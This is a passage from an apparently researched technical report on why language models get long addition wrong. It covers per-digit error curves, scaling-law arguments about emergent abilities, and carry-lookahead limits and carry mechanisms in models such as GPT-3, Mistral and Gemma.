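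The 32-bit model's accuracy hardly falls, while the 16-bit model's follows the product curve closely up to 24 digits and then drops below it. GPT-4o's accuracy falls much faster than the curve. The curve would match GPT-4o's scores only if the error rate per digit rose from about 3% in the shortest of these ranges to 8% and then 10%.

*Number Cookbook* also scored each digit separately. GPT-4o's addition answers usually had about the right number of digits, but the share of correct digits fell sharply as the numbers got longer. Some of these errors may occur because the model can't reliably find the digits it needs to add, so even a perfect addition circuit would sometimes get the wrong input. When asked only to return the digit at a given position in numbers of 15 to 20 digits, GPT-4o was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

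An earlier version of Yan's paper gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy at each length from one to six digits. Accuracy was 99.7% at three digits, which implies 99.4% at six under the product curve. The measured accuracy was 95.5% at four digits, 93.2% at five and 95.3% at six. The exact values are uncertain because the published version reports a lower overall accuracy for this model (93.6% instead of 97.3%). Most of the drop comes between three and four digits, where Llama's numbers go from one token to two, and there is no steady decline after that. The number of tokens may therefore matter more than the number of digits.

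## Model size and the error on each token

The product curve needs the accuracy on each digit, which the circuits don't supply. Another approach is to measure how that accuracy changes as models get larger. If it improves in a regular way, tests on small models might be enough to predict how well a larger one will add.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. Arithmetic was a prominent example. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the answers. It is still the best-known attempt to derive arithmetic accuracy from model size.

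### From loss to exact-match accuracy

The argument starts from scaling laws, the observation that a network's loss falls smoothly as it gets more parameters, data or computing power. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is 0 if the model was certain of the right token and about 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half. Three steps lead from loss to accuracy:

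1. The loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so loss = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative.
2. The probability of getting one token right is p = exp(−loss).
3. An answer of k tokens is right only if every token is right. If errors are independent, accuracy is p^k, which equals exp(−k × loss).

The third step is the product curve again, with p now depending on the size of the model. For illustration, suppose the loss is 1 for a model with a billion parameters and falls to a third with every tenfold increase in size. For answers of five tokens, the formula gives:

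| Parameters | Loss per token | One given token right | All five tokens right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 0.7% | 3.2 |
| 10 billion | 0.33 | 72% | 19% | 1.4 |
| 100 billion | 0.11 | 89% | 57% | 0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.04 | 96% | 83% | 0.2 |

The loss falls by the same factor in every row, but someone who looked only at exact-match accuracy would conclude that the small model can't add and the large one usually can. On a test of only 50 questions, the smallest model would score zero about seven times in ten, even though its true accuracy is above zero.

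The formula also predicts that accuracy falls to 50% when k is 0.69 divided by the loss, so in this example the length at which accuracy reaches 50% triples with every tenfold increase in parameters. This is quite a strong prediction, because the loss alone determines a given model's accuracy at every length.

The first step relies on scaling laws, which describe the average loss on ordinary text, and the digits of sums are a tiny part of that text. Schaeffer and colleagues say they use the power law only as an illustration, and any smooth decline would support their argument. The second step assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it always picks the most likely token instead, a probability of 60% for the right digit is enough to get that digit right every time.

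### Tests on the GPT-3 family

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

For answers of four or five digits, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as models grew when outputs were scored by exact match. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. If an answer has k tokens and each is independently correct with probability p, this distance is about k(1 − p), so it shrinks in proportion to the error on each token. The models improved smoothly with size on this measure.

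They also generated many more test problems. Every model now scored above chance even by exact match, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy fell by roughly the same factor with each additional token in the answer.

Two further results support the point about scoring. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives no partial credit. The researchers also deliberately produced a jump in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Its accuracy on single images rose smoothly with size, but the share of groups in which it got every image right rose abruptly.

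The predictions about GPT-3 came from the formula, so the tests could have contradicted them. But they concerned the shape of the curves. Nobody forecast the largest model's score by estimating c and α from the three smaller models. Four sizes also can't show much about the shape of a curve, especially when the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts of measurement, but they do not claim that emergent abilities never occur. Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

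### GPT-3 on longer numbers

In those tests the answers varied in length, but each task used operands of a fixed length. Lengthening the operands is a harder test, because the formula then holds only if the error on each token stays the same while the problem changes. The scores OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020 allow a rough version of this test. The prompts included worked examples. The table also gives results for the second-largest model, which has 13 billion parameters. The last column assumes that the largest model gets each digit right equally often at every length, at a rate calculated from its three-digit score.

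| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters | 175 billion, with constant per-digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% | about 86% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | about 80% | 80% (used to set the rate) |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% | about 75% |
| Five-digit addition | under 10% | about 9% | about 70% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | about 29% | not calculated |

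The formula fits these scores badly. The larger model's three-digit score implies 93% accuracy on each digit, which would give about 75% on four-digit sums, three times the reported score. If the smaller model solves half of the two-digit sums, it should solve about 35% of the three-digit ones, but it solved fewer than 10%. The formula would match the larger model's scores only if the error on each digit rose from 7% at three digits to 29% at four and 38% at five.

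Carries can't account for such a rise, because the chance that a carry enters a column is already close to one half after two columns and hardly changes as the numbers get longer.

Tokenization is a more plausible cause, since GPT-3's tokenizer cuts numbers irregularly. The formula should count tokens instead of digits, but that change alone doesn't make it fit the results. If every three-digit answer were a single token that the model got right 80% of the time, a four-digit answer made of two tokens would be right 64% of the time. For accuracy to fall to 25%, the four-digit answer would need about six tokens, which is more than it has digits.

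The irregular cuts could still make each token harder to get right. A four-digit number may split after its first, second or third digit, so the model has to work out which parts of the two numbers belong together. Singh and Strouse showed that GPT-3.5 lost a large part of its accuracy when chunks were badly aligned, even though its tokenizer is more regular. The review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the choice of tokenizer measurably affects several numerical skills. Another possible cause is that models learn skills roughly in order of how often the training text requires them, and long sums are rare. The published scores aren't enough to separate these causes. In either case, p depends on the length of the numbers as well as the size of the model, so the loss at one length doesn't determine the accuracy at another.

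### One wrong digit after another

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula falsely assumes that errors are independent and that every token has the same error rate. They keep the first assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones, and the second because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the scope of their paper. Data from a small Google model show how much these assumptions matter for short sums.

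*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on 319,972 sums with answers below 1,000. The model got 3,329 of them wrong, or 1.04%. The units digit was wrong in 537 of these answers, the tens digit in 2,203, and the hundreds digit in 3,328.

The error rate is therefore about six times as high for the hundreds as for the units. Errors in different digits also often occur in the same answers. If errors in the three digits had been independent at these rates, about 6,000 answers would have been wrong, nearly twice the actual number. The hundreds digit comes first in the answer, so a mistake there may lead to mistakes in later digits, although a single cause could also affect several digits at once.

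The assumption that errors are independent is false, but it changes the predicted accuracy on three-digit sums by less than one percentage point. On long numbers, errors that cluster in the same answers would make accuracy fall more slowly than the formula implies. GPT-3's accuracy fell faster, so its error rate must have risen enough to more than offset any clustering.

### Sizes within other model families

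Newer studies compare several sizes of the same model, but few also vary the number of digits. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) gives average accuracy over 14 basic mathematical tasks. Meta's Llama 3 models scored 16% at 1 billion parameters, 43% at 3 billion, 49% at 8 billion and 75% at 70 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models scored 63.7% at 14 billion and 72.9% at 32 billion.

Qwen3's score instead fell from 86.5% at 14 billion parameters to 84.1% at 32 billion. This drop may be noise, since the paper gives uncertainties of about 3.5 points for most of its Llama scores. Llama's uneven gains are harder to attribute to noise. Its score rose 26 points from 1 to 3 billion parameters, but only 6 from 3 to 8 billion. However, the two smaller models belong to Llama 3.2 and the two larger ones to Llama 3.1, so their training differed as well as their size. The scores also average over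 quite different tasks, so they don't give the error on each token of a sum.

Size predicts accuracy even less well across model families. *Close enough?* (2026) tested three small models on the same 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, while the larger Llama-3.2-3B got 25.0% and Gemma 4 E2B got 28.8%. Tokenization doesn't explain the gap between Qwen and Gemma, since both split numbers into single digits. A researcher who had estimated c and α for Qwen would therefore have to estimate them again for Llama and Gemma.

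*Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3, varying the number of digits in the operands and the number of operations in a problem separately. In one condition, the models wrote the problem in Lean, a formal language, and a computer evaluated the expression. At all three sizes, this raised average accuracy and made it fall less as the operands got longer. Accuracy also fell less steeply as the number of operations increased, but only in the models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

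Handing the calculation to a computer reduces the decline with operand length, which suggests that much of the decline comes from the calculation itself. Some of the rest could come from copying, since a model that writes a sum in Lean still has to copy every digit of the operands.

Comparisons between sizes also need to hold reasoning constant. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested large models from that year and required the first 15 significant digits of an answer to be right:

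| Model | Reasoning | Addition | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 72.2% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Google hasn't published the sizes of its two models, but Pro is more capable than Flash and presumably larger. Pro scored 10 points higher on addition and 7 higher on multiplication, and the slight difference in reasoning may account for part of that. Reasoning at length raised GPT-5's score by 22 points on addition and 84 on multiplication. If one model reasons longer than another, a difference in their scores could easily come from the reasoning rather than from size.

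### Keeping a running sum

The most careful comparison of model sizes within families tests many short additions instead of one long one. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running sum and wrote the new total without any working. The researchers used Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion.

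They start from the same formula as Schaeffer and colleagues, with turns in place of tokens. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, its chance of having made no mistake falls to a chosen success rate s after

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

turns. With s set at 50%, they call H the horizon length. It corresponds to the half-accuracy length, except that it counts turns instead of digits. Sinha and colleagues conclude that progress may look slow on short tasks while the length of task that models can complete grows quickly.

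In the first turn, every model except the two with 4 billion parameters was almost always right. The larger models still stayed accurate for considerably more turns, and the gains did not appear to shrink with size. The researchers declined to derive a scaling law from at most four sizes per family. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn, much higher than the first turn suggests.

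The running sum starts at 0, so the first turn requires only a lookup, which may account for some of the difference. But the models were also much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so neither skill alone seems to be the main difficulty. The numbers don't get much longer either, since the total after 15 turns is typically only a few hundred, positive or negative.

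The accuracy of individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but larger models lost less. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect with an error-free history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show self-conditioning.

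Self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell below 50% so early. A series of turns counts as correct only if it contains no mistakes, and a model's history is free of errors until it makes its first one. Likewise, the first wrong digit in a long sum makes the answer fail exact match, whether or not it causes more wrong digits. Exact match therefore depends on how likely the model is to make its first mistake at each point. In the running sum, this chance depends on the size of the model and on how much text has come before.

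Greater size also did little for models that had to do several additions at once. When the researchers gave several words in a single turn and asked for the total directly, no model could handle more than six words at 80% accuracy, including Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. GPT-5, which could reason first, handled 2,176. Extra parameters did reduce errors when models did the additions in a series of separate steps.

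### Why larger models make fewer errors

The formula starts from a measured loss instead of a circuit, so it describes how errors on single tokens combine into wrong answers, but not why a larger model should make fewer of those errors. Without that explanation, it's hard to know whether the trend will continue at the next model size or for longer numbers.

One possible reason is that larger models contain several circuits for the same calculation, so a mistake in one matters less. Sinha and colleagues, who mention this idea, tried to imitate the effect by combining several answers from the same model, for example by majority vote, but this did not reproduce the gains from larger models. The result is only weak evidence against the idea. If the model's circuits usually make the same mistake, a vote among its answers will repeat it, while a larger model might have learned circuits that fail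 in different cases.

A larger network can also learn a different algorithm. For example, the small addition networks of Quirke and colleagues needed a second layer to resolve long cascades of carries. This kind of change needn't follow a smooth power law. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a related proposal that the power law has breaks. They accept that some abilities may appear abruptly for such reasons, while others only seem to because of how they are scored.

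A sudden change of algorithm would be easy to miss in the loss. Long cascades cause the one-layer circuit to get about 0.45% of digits wrong, so a network that learned to resolve them would improve its per-digit accuracy by less than half a percentage point. On 50-digit sums, the same change would raise exact-match accuracy from about 80% to nearly 100%. Exact match would exaggerate the improvement on each digit, but it would also make the change of algorithm easier to notice.

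## Looking one digit ahead for the carry

The product curve needs an error rate for each digit, but neither the digit circuits nor model size gave one that held for longer numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation*, by Baeumel and colleagues, describes a lookahead of only one column for the carry. This limit could provide the error rate, because how often a model with it has to guess can be calculated from the digit statistics.

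They tested Mistral-7B and the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. All three write numbers one digit at a time, unlike Llama 3, which they also tested. Every operand was between 100 and 899, and sums of two operands also had three-digit answers. The prompts were bare sums such as "147 + 255 =", either alone or after one solved example.

### What the model knows before it writes

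The idea came from probes that Baeumel and colleagues trained on 4,500 sums and tested on another 500. Each probe was trained to predict one digit of the answer from one layer's activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

In Mistral and Gemma-2-9B, probes could read only the hundreds digit with high accuracy at this point. They were less accurate on the tens digit, and their accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with 10% for guessing. In Llama, probes could read all three digits, as expected for a model that has to produce them in a single token. The researchers concluded that Mistral and Gemma don't use the units digit when they produce the hundreds digit.

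I don't think the probes can show that. To write the hundreds digit correctly, a model needs to compute whether the units produce a carry, but it doesn't need the units digit of the sum. Suppose it represented the carry and nothing else about the units. The most accurate probe for the units digit would then answer 0 if there is a carry and 9 if there isn't, since 10 and 9 are the most common sums in those two cases. That would be right for 9 + 10 = 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. So a model that computed the carry perfectly might still give a probe accuracy of around 19%. A probe trained to read the carry itself would have been a better test.

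### The rule and its forecast

When adding two numbers, the rule adds one to a column if the column to its right sums to 10 or more. It adds nothing if that sum is 8 or less. If the sum is exactly 9, it adds either one or nothing, with equal probability. In 147 + 293, the tens sum to 13, so the rule correctly gives 4 as the first digit. In 147 + 255, the tens sum to 9, so it is equally likely to give 3 or 4, although the right digit is 4.

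The rule also covers longer lists of numbers. The largest carry that k digits in the units column can produce is m, which is 9k/10 rounded down. The rule calculates the carry from the next column twice, once with an incoming carry of 0 and once with an incoming carry of m. If the two results differ, one is chosen at random.

Baeumel and colleagues turn this into a forecast by counting column sums. Two digits can add up to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, and only the value 9 leaves the carry uncertain. The expected accuracy on the first digit is then

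(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%.

This treats all 19 sums as equally likely, which they aren't. Only one pair of digits sums to 0, but ten pairs sum to 9. With random digits the uncertain case comes up 10% of the time, not 5.3%, and a coin flip is wrong in half of those cases, so the forecast should be 95%. (Keeping only sums with three-digit answers changes this by about 0.1 points.)

| | First digit right, no example | First digit right, one example |
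|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Rule, as published | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Rule, with random digits | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The correction matters because Baeumel and colleagues describe the rule as an upper bound on what the models can do. Gemma-2-9B scored 1.4 points above the published figure and nearly 4 points above the corrected one. With 5,000 sums, the result would usually vary by only about 0.3 points by chance.

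Better guessing can't explain the gap either. The units produce a carry slightly less than half the time, so a model that used only the next column could do a little better than random guessing by always predicting no carry. That would bring its accuracy to about 96%. Gemma-2-9B must be using some information from columns further right.

### Sums chosen by their carries

The overall score doesn't show where errors occur, so Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums for each of five carry patterns. The table gives the share of first digits each model got right.

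| Carry pattern | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens don't sum to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 = 361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 = 401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

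This is good evidence that the rule correctly identifies which problems are harder for the models. All three models are nearly perfect when the next column is enough to determine the carry, and clearly worse when it isn't. A general weakness at carrying would have lowered the scores in the second and third rows too.

But the same table contradicts the coin-flip explanation. A model that uses only the next column can't distinguish the last two rows, because the tens digits add up to 9 in both. Any bias towards carrying would raise its accuracy in one row and lower it equally in the other, so the two accuracies should add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B. With 100 sums in each set, these excesses are much too large to be due to chance.

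Baeumel and colleagues noticed that Gemma-2-9B did better than expected on cascading carries, and suggest that it tends to add the carry when uncertain. That tendency can't fully explain the results, because 94% in one row would then mean about 6% in the other, where the measured figure is 80%. The model probably takes the carry from the units into account in roughly three-quarters of these problems and guesses in the rest. For the other two models, the share would be a little under half.

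One wrong guess about a carry can make two or three digits of the answer wrong. If a model writes 3 instead of 4 as the first digit of 246 + 155, it tends to answer 391 rather than 301, which keeps the answer closer to the correct sum, 401. If it wrongly starts 256 + 142 with a 4, it tends to write 400 instead of 398.

The five sets allow a rough estimate of how much of the total error comes from columns that sum to 9, if each set is weighted by how often its carry pattern occurs in random sums. For Gemma-2-9B, such columns should cause errors in about 1.4% of first digits. The model's actual error rate was 1.2%, so these columns seem to account for nearly all of its errors. For Mistral the estimate is 2.6%, compared with an actual error rate of 6.0%, and for Gemma-2-2B it is 2.8%, compared with 7.8%.

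More than half of the errors in the two weaker models therefore have some other cause. For Mistral, that cause is unclear. The model made no first-digit mistakes on the 300 sums in the first three rows, but its score on random sums implies that it should have made about 11. The sums in the special sets may have been easier for some reason unrelated to carries.

### A carry signal in Gemma

Baeumel and colleagues also searched for the part of the network that looks one digit ahead. The obvious candidate was the tens circuit that *Modular Arithmetic* had found in Gemma-2-9B just before the model writes the hundreds digit.

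To test it, they took 200 pairs of sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, which has no carry, and 347 + 482 = 829, where adding the tens produces one. They copied the tens circuit's activity from the second sum into the first. If the circuit supplies the carry, the first digit should change from 5 to 6. The probability of 5 fell by 49.6 percentage points on average, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8.

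So the circuit affects the carry, and almost all the probability that left one digit went to the other. In Llama 3 8B, copying the tens circuit between the same two sums had mostly changed the tens digit without adding a carry to the hundreds. The two models seem to handle carries differently, perhaps because Llama produces the tens and hundreds together and Gemma does not.

The experiment shows that Gemma looks at least one column ahead, but leaves open whether it looks further. To show that it doesn't, one would have to change only the units in a sum whose tens add up to 9 and check that the hundreds digit stays the same. *Modular Arithmetic* found no units circuit at this step, but Gemma-2-9B's scores on the last two sets mean that information about the units does reach the hundreds digit. It may travel through attention heads, or through neurons that the selection missed.

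### Does size make a difference?

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the limit applies regardless of a model's size. An earlier version of their paper left this open because they had not yet tested larger models. The published version adds Llama-3-70B.

Llama got every first digit right in the last two of the five sets, so it can resolve a carry that cascades across two columns within a single token. The researchers therefore tested it on six-digit numbers, which it splits into two tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the first token of the answer is 223. The hundreds digits sum to 9 and receive a carry from the tens, so a model that looks only one column past the token can't determine whether to write 222 or 223.

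Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in sums like this one. The 70B model got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of sums with a carry directly from the hundreds, and 48% of sums with a cascading carry.

The drop occurs where expected, but it is weak evidence. The larger model got only 70–79% of digits right even without carries, so most of its errors have nothing to do with lookahead. There was also no set in which the hundreds digits summed to 9 without a carry, so we can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that tends not to carry. The test also doesn't measure how often the 70B model looks further ahead than the 8B one.

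The two Gemma models allow a better comparison, because they come from the same family and were both given all five tests. Averaged over the two difficult sets, the smaller model got 71.5% of first digits right and the larger one 87%. The larger model's error rate in uncertain columns was less than half the smaller model's. On this evidence, the larger model has the same weakness, but it is much milder. Two models are too few to show a trend, and they may also differ in their training.

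### Adding more numbers

The rule should matter more when there are more numbers to add, because larger carries make more column sums uncertain. With four operands, the carry into a column can be as large as 3, so a column that sums to 7, 8 or 9 may or may not reach 10 once the carry is added. Sums of 17 to 19 and 27 to 29 are uncertain in the same way, for 20 and 30. Baeumel and colleagues count 9 uncertain sums out of 37 possible ones and forecast 87.8% accuracy.

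The correction is easy here too. If the digits are random, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, however many numbers there are. The carry is uncertain if that last digit is one of the m highest, which has probability m/10. A coin flip then gives an accuracy of

1 − m/20,

which is 85% for four operands.

The published paper only plots the accuracies, but the earlier version lists them. The table shows Mistral's accuracies when it is given no solved example, measured on 5,000 problems for each number of operands.

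| Operands | Rule, as published | Rule, with random digits | Mistral-7B, first digit | Mistral-7B, units digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 64.0% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 49.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 32.9% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 60% | 29.6% | 13.7% |
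| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 10.6% |

(The published 54.0% for eleven operands looks like a slip, since the paper's own formula gives 55%.)

Up to about five operands, the first-digit scores run roughly parallel to the forecast and a few points below it. The corrected forecast is closer to the scores than the published one is. Beyond that, Mistral scores far below the forecast. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few examples of such long lists in training. By eleven operands, Mistral does worse than it would by always writing 5, which would be right about half the time because the total is usually near 5,500.

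The units digit is a bigger problem for the explanation. It needs no carry or lookahead, so a model whose only fault was the one-column limit should always get it right. Instead, accuracy falls faster on the units digit than on the first digit. With four operands, Mistral gets the first digit right and the units digit wrong in at least 15% of problems. Some of these mistakes could follow from an earlier wrong digit, such as the tens, but the model probably also has trouble adding a column of four digits.

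The forecast is also questionable because a model that sees only one column ahead need not guess at random when the rule treats the carry as uncertain. With eleven numbers, the carry into a column is nearly always between 3 and 7. If the next column sums to 51, the rule treats its carry as uncertain because an incoming carry of 9 would bring the total to 60. But an incoming carry of 9 is very rare, so the carry out is almost certainly 5. If it always picked the more likely carry, such a model would get the first digit right about 94% of the time with four operands and about 93% with eleven.

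So the forecast declines steeply because of the assumed coin flip, not the short lookahead. The models might guess that crudely, but nobody has shown it, and some results suggest they don't. With one solved example in the prompt, Mistral got 93.8% of first digits right for three operands, and Gemma-7B, an older Google model, got 96.5%. These scores exceed both the published version of the supposed ceiling and the corrected one.

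I would therefore put much more weight on the two-operand results than on this curve. I would expect agreement over the first few rows if the model follows the rule, but also if it just gets steadily worse at adding longer lists.

### Extending the rule to longer numbers

Baeumel and colleagues varied how many numbers the models had to add but mostly used three-digit numbers. The arithmetic that follows is this report's extension of their rule to longer numbers.

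In a sum of two L-digit numbers, every column except the units can receive a carry, so there are L − 1 columns where a sum of 9 forces a guess. Each guess comes up with probability 0.1 and is wrong half the time. If the model makes no other mistakes, exact-match accuracy is

A(L) = 0.95^(L−1).

The predicted accuracy is 63% at 10 digits and falls to 50% between 14 and 15 digits. A model that looks ahead w columns has to guess only when the digits in each of those columns sum to 9. Each extra column therefore makes guessing ten times rarer, and the error per digit is about 0.5 × 10^(−w).

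| Lookahead | 10 digits | 20 digits | 50 digits | 100 digits | Half-accuracy length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 63% | 38% | 8% | 0.6% | about 14 |
| 2 columns | 96% | 91% | 79% | 61% | about 140 |
| 3 columns | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 95% | about 1,390 |

The curve is a forecast, since it uses only the rule and the digit statistics. It is also very sensitive to the one thing it takes from the models. On three-digit sums, the difference between a lookahead of one column and two is a few percentage points, which other errors could easily hide. On 50-digit sums it is the difference between nearly always failing and usually succeeding. The small one-layer network with a lookahead of two columns comes out at a similar place to the second row, with a half-accuracy length of around 155 digits. (It is slightly higher because that network never carries when it can't see far enough, which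 is right a little more than half the time.)

Accuracy with a partial lookahead falls between the rows. If Gemma-2-9B made the same errors in every column of a long sum as it did on the five sets, its accuracy would fall to 50% at about 45 digits, three times as many as under the strict rule. Gemma-2-2B's would fall to 50% at about 16. These two figures are not pure forecasts, because they depend on accuracies measured at three digits.

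For Llama, token boundaries matter instead of columns. If it resolves every cascade inside a token but looks only one column past the token's end, it has to guess at most about once every three digits, and its half-accuracy length would be about 43 digits.

We can check the short end of this curve against measurements of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from the earlier version of Yan's paper. Llama splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so a five- or six-digit sum has one boundary where the model may have to guess, and accuracy should be 95%. A four-digit answer splits into three digits and one, and the units column never receives a carry, so the model doesn't have to guess. But about 60% of sums of four-digit numbers have a five-digit answer, where it may have to guess, so expected accuracy is 97%.

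| Operand length | One column past the token | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 97% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 93.2% |
| 6 | 95% | 95.3% |

The curve matches the measured values surprisingly well for one with no fitted constants, and it accounts for both the drop after three digits and the lack of a steady decline after that. I would still be careful with it, because the measured values are uncertain and splitting a number into two tokens could lower accuracy by a few points for other reasons. One could test this explanation by checking whether the wrong answers are the ones where the column after the boundary sums to 9.

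### Carry heads in Mistral-7B

Another study of Mistral-7B, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in 2025, tested much longer sums. It found attention heads that handle carries of different lengths, and intervening in the model raised its accuracy on 20-digit addition from 2% to 38%.

The one-column rule gives an accuracy of 0.95¹⁹ = 38% for 20-digit sums. The intervention may have removed every other kind of error, leaving Mistral limited only by its lookahead.

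That is probably a coincidence. An average error of 5% per column gives 38% accuracy at 20 digits whatever causes the errors, so that one figure isn't enough to identify the cause. The ceiling is wrong for Mistral, which did much better than a coin flip when the tens summed to 9. With the error rates from the five sets, its ceiling at 20 digits would be about 60%. The heads are also evidence against a strict limit of one column. If some of them handle longer carries, the model has at least some means of looking further, and an intervention that made better use of those heads should raise the ceiling.

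The original 2% accuracy is more informative. If errors were independent and equally common in every column, accuracy that low would require an error rate of about 19% per column, nearly four times the rate the rule implies. If the lookahead limit alone would leave 38% of answers correct, other errors leave only about one in twenty of those correct.

Mistral's errors on short sums don't predict this either. In the earlier version of *The Lookahead Limitation*, the model got 93.4% of three-digit sums entirely right. At the same error rate, it would get between 27% and 63% of 20-digit sums right, depending on whether errors are counted per uncertain column or per digit. The two studies may have used different prompts, but the difference would need to have a large effect to explain that gap. More likely, some other kind of error becomes more common in each column as the numbers get longer. Missed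 carries can't cause such a rise in Mistral, just as they couldn't in GPT-3.

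## The carry as a continuous quantity

Mistral and the Gemma models did better than a coin flip when the next column summed to 9, so some information from columns further right must reach them. A model could have this information if it kept an approximate total of everything to the right instead of a yes-or-no flag for the carry. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that language models do this, and make mistakes when noise pushes the total past the point where a carry begins.

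### Adding by turning a dial

Earlier work on two-digit sums had suggested that models add with continuous quantities. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave three models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Every number and answer was a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

Researchers found that some language models represent a number by its size and by its position on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call this pattern a generalized helix. To add two numbers, a model adds their angles. In 47 + 55, the angles on the circle of 10 are 0.7 and 0.5 of a turn, which add up to 1.2 turns. The 0.2 left over gives a units digit of 2. On the circle of 100, the same numbers make 0.47 + 0.55 = 1.02 turns.

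In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn that helix into an answer. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activity at a number's token with values from the helix formula, those values kept most of the real activity's effect on the answer. They could not isolate the step that adds the angles. The evidence was weaker for Llama, which may also use other methods.

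Finding circles in a model does not prove that the model uses them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found patterns with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model it examined. But an LSTM, an older type of network, separated the ten possible remainders after division by 10 far less well than a transformer did, even though its period-10 pattern was stronger.

Models may represent numbers on circles because a straight line is too imprecise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's representations of the numbers up to 99 and tried adding along it. The line fitted very well (R² = 0.997), but this method got fewer than 20% of sums with answers up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. They thus derived accuracy from measured imprecision, though for a method GPT-J doesn't seem to use. Goodfire suggests that large circles are imprecise too, and that smaller ones help to tell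 neighbouring numbers apart.

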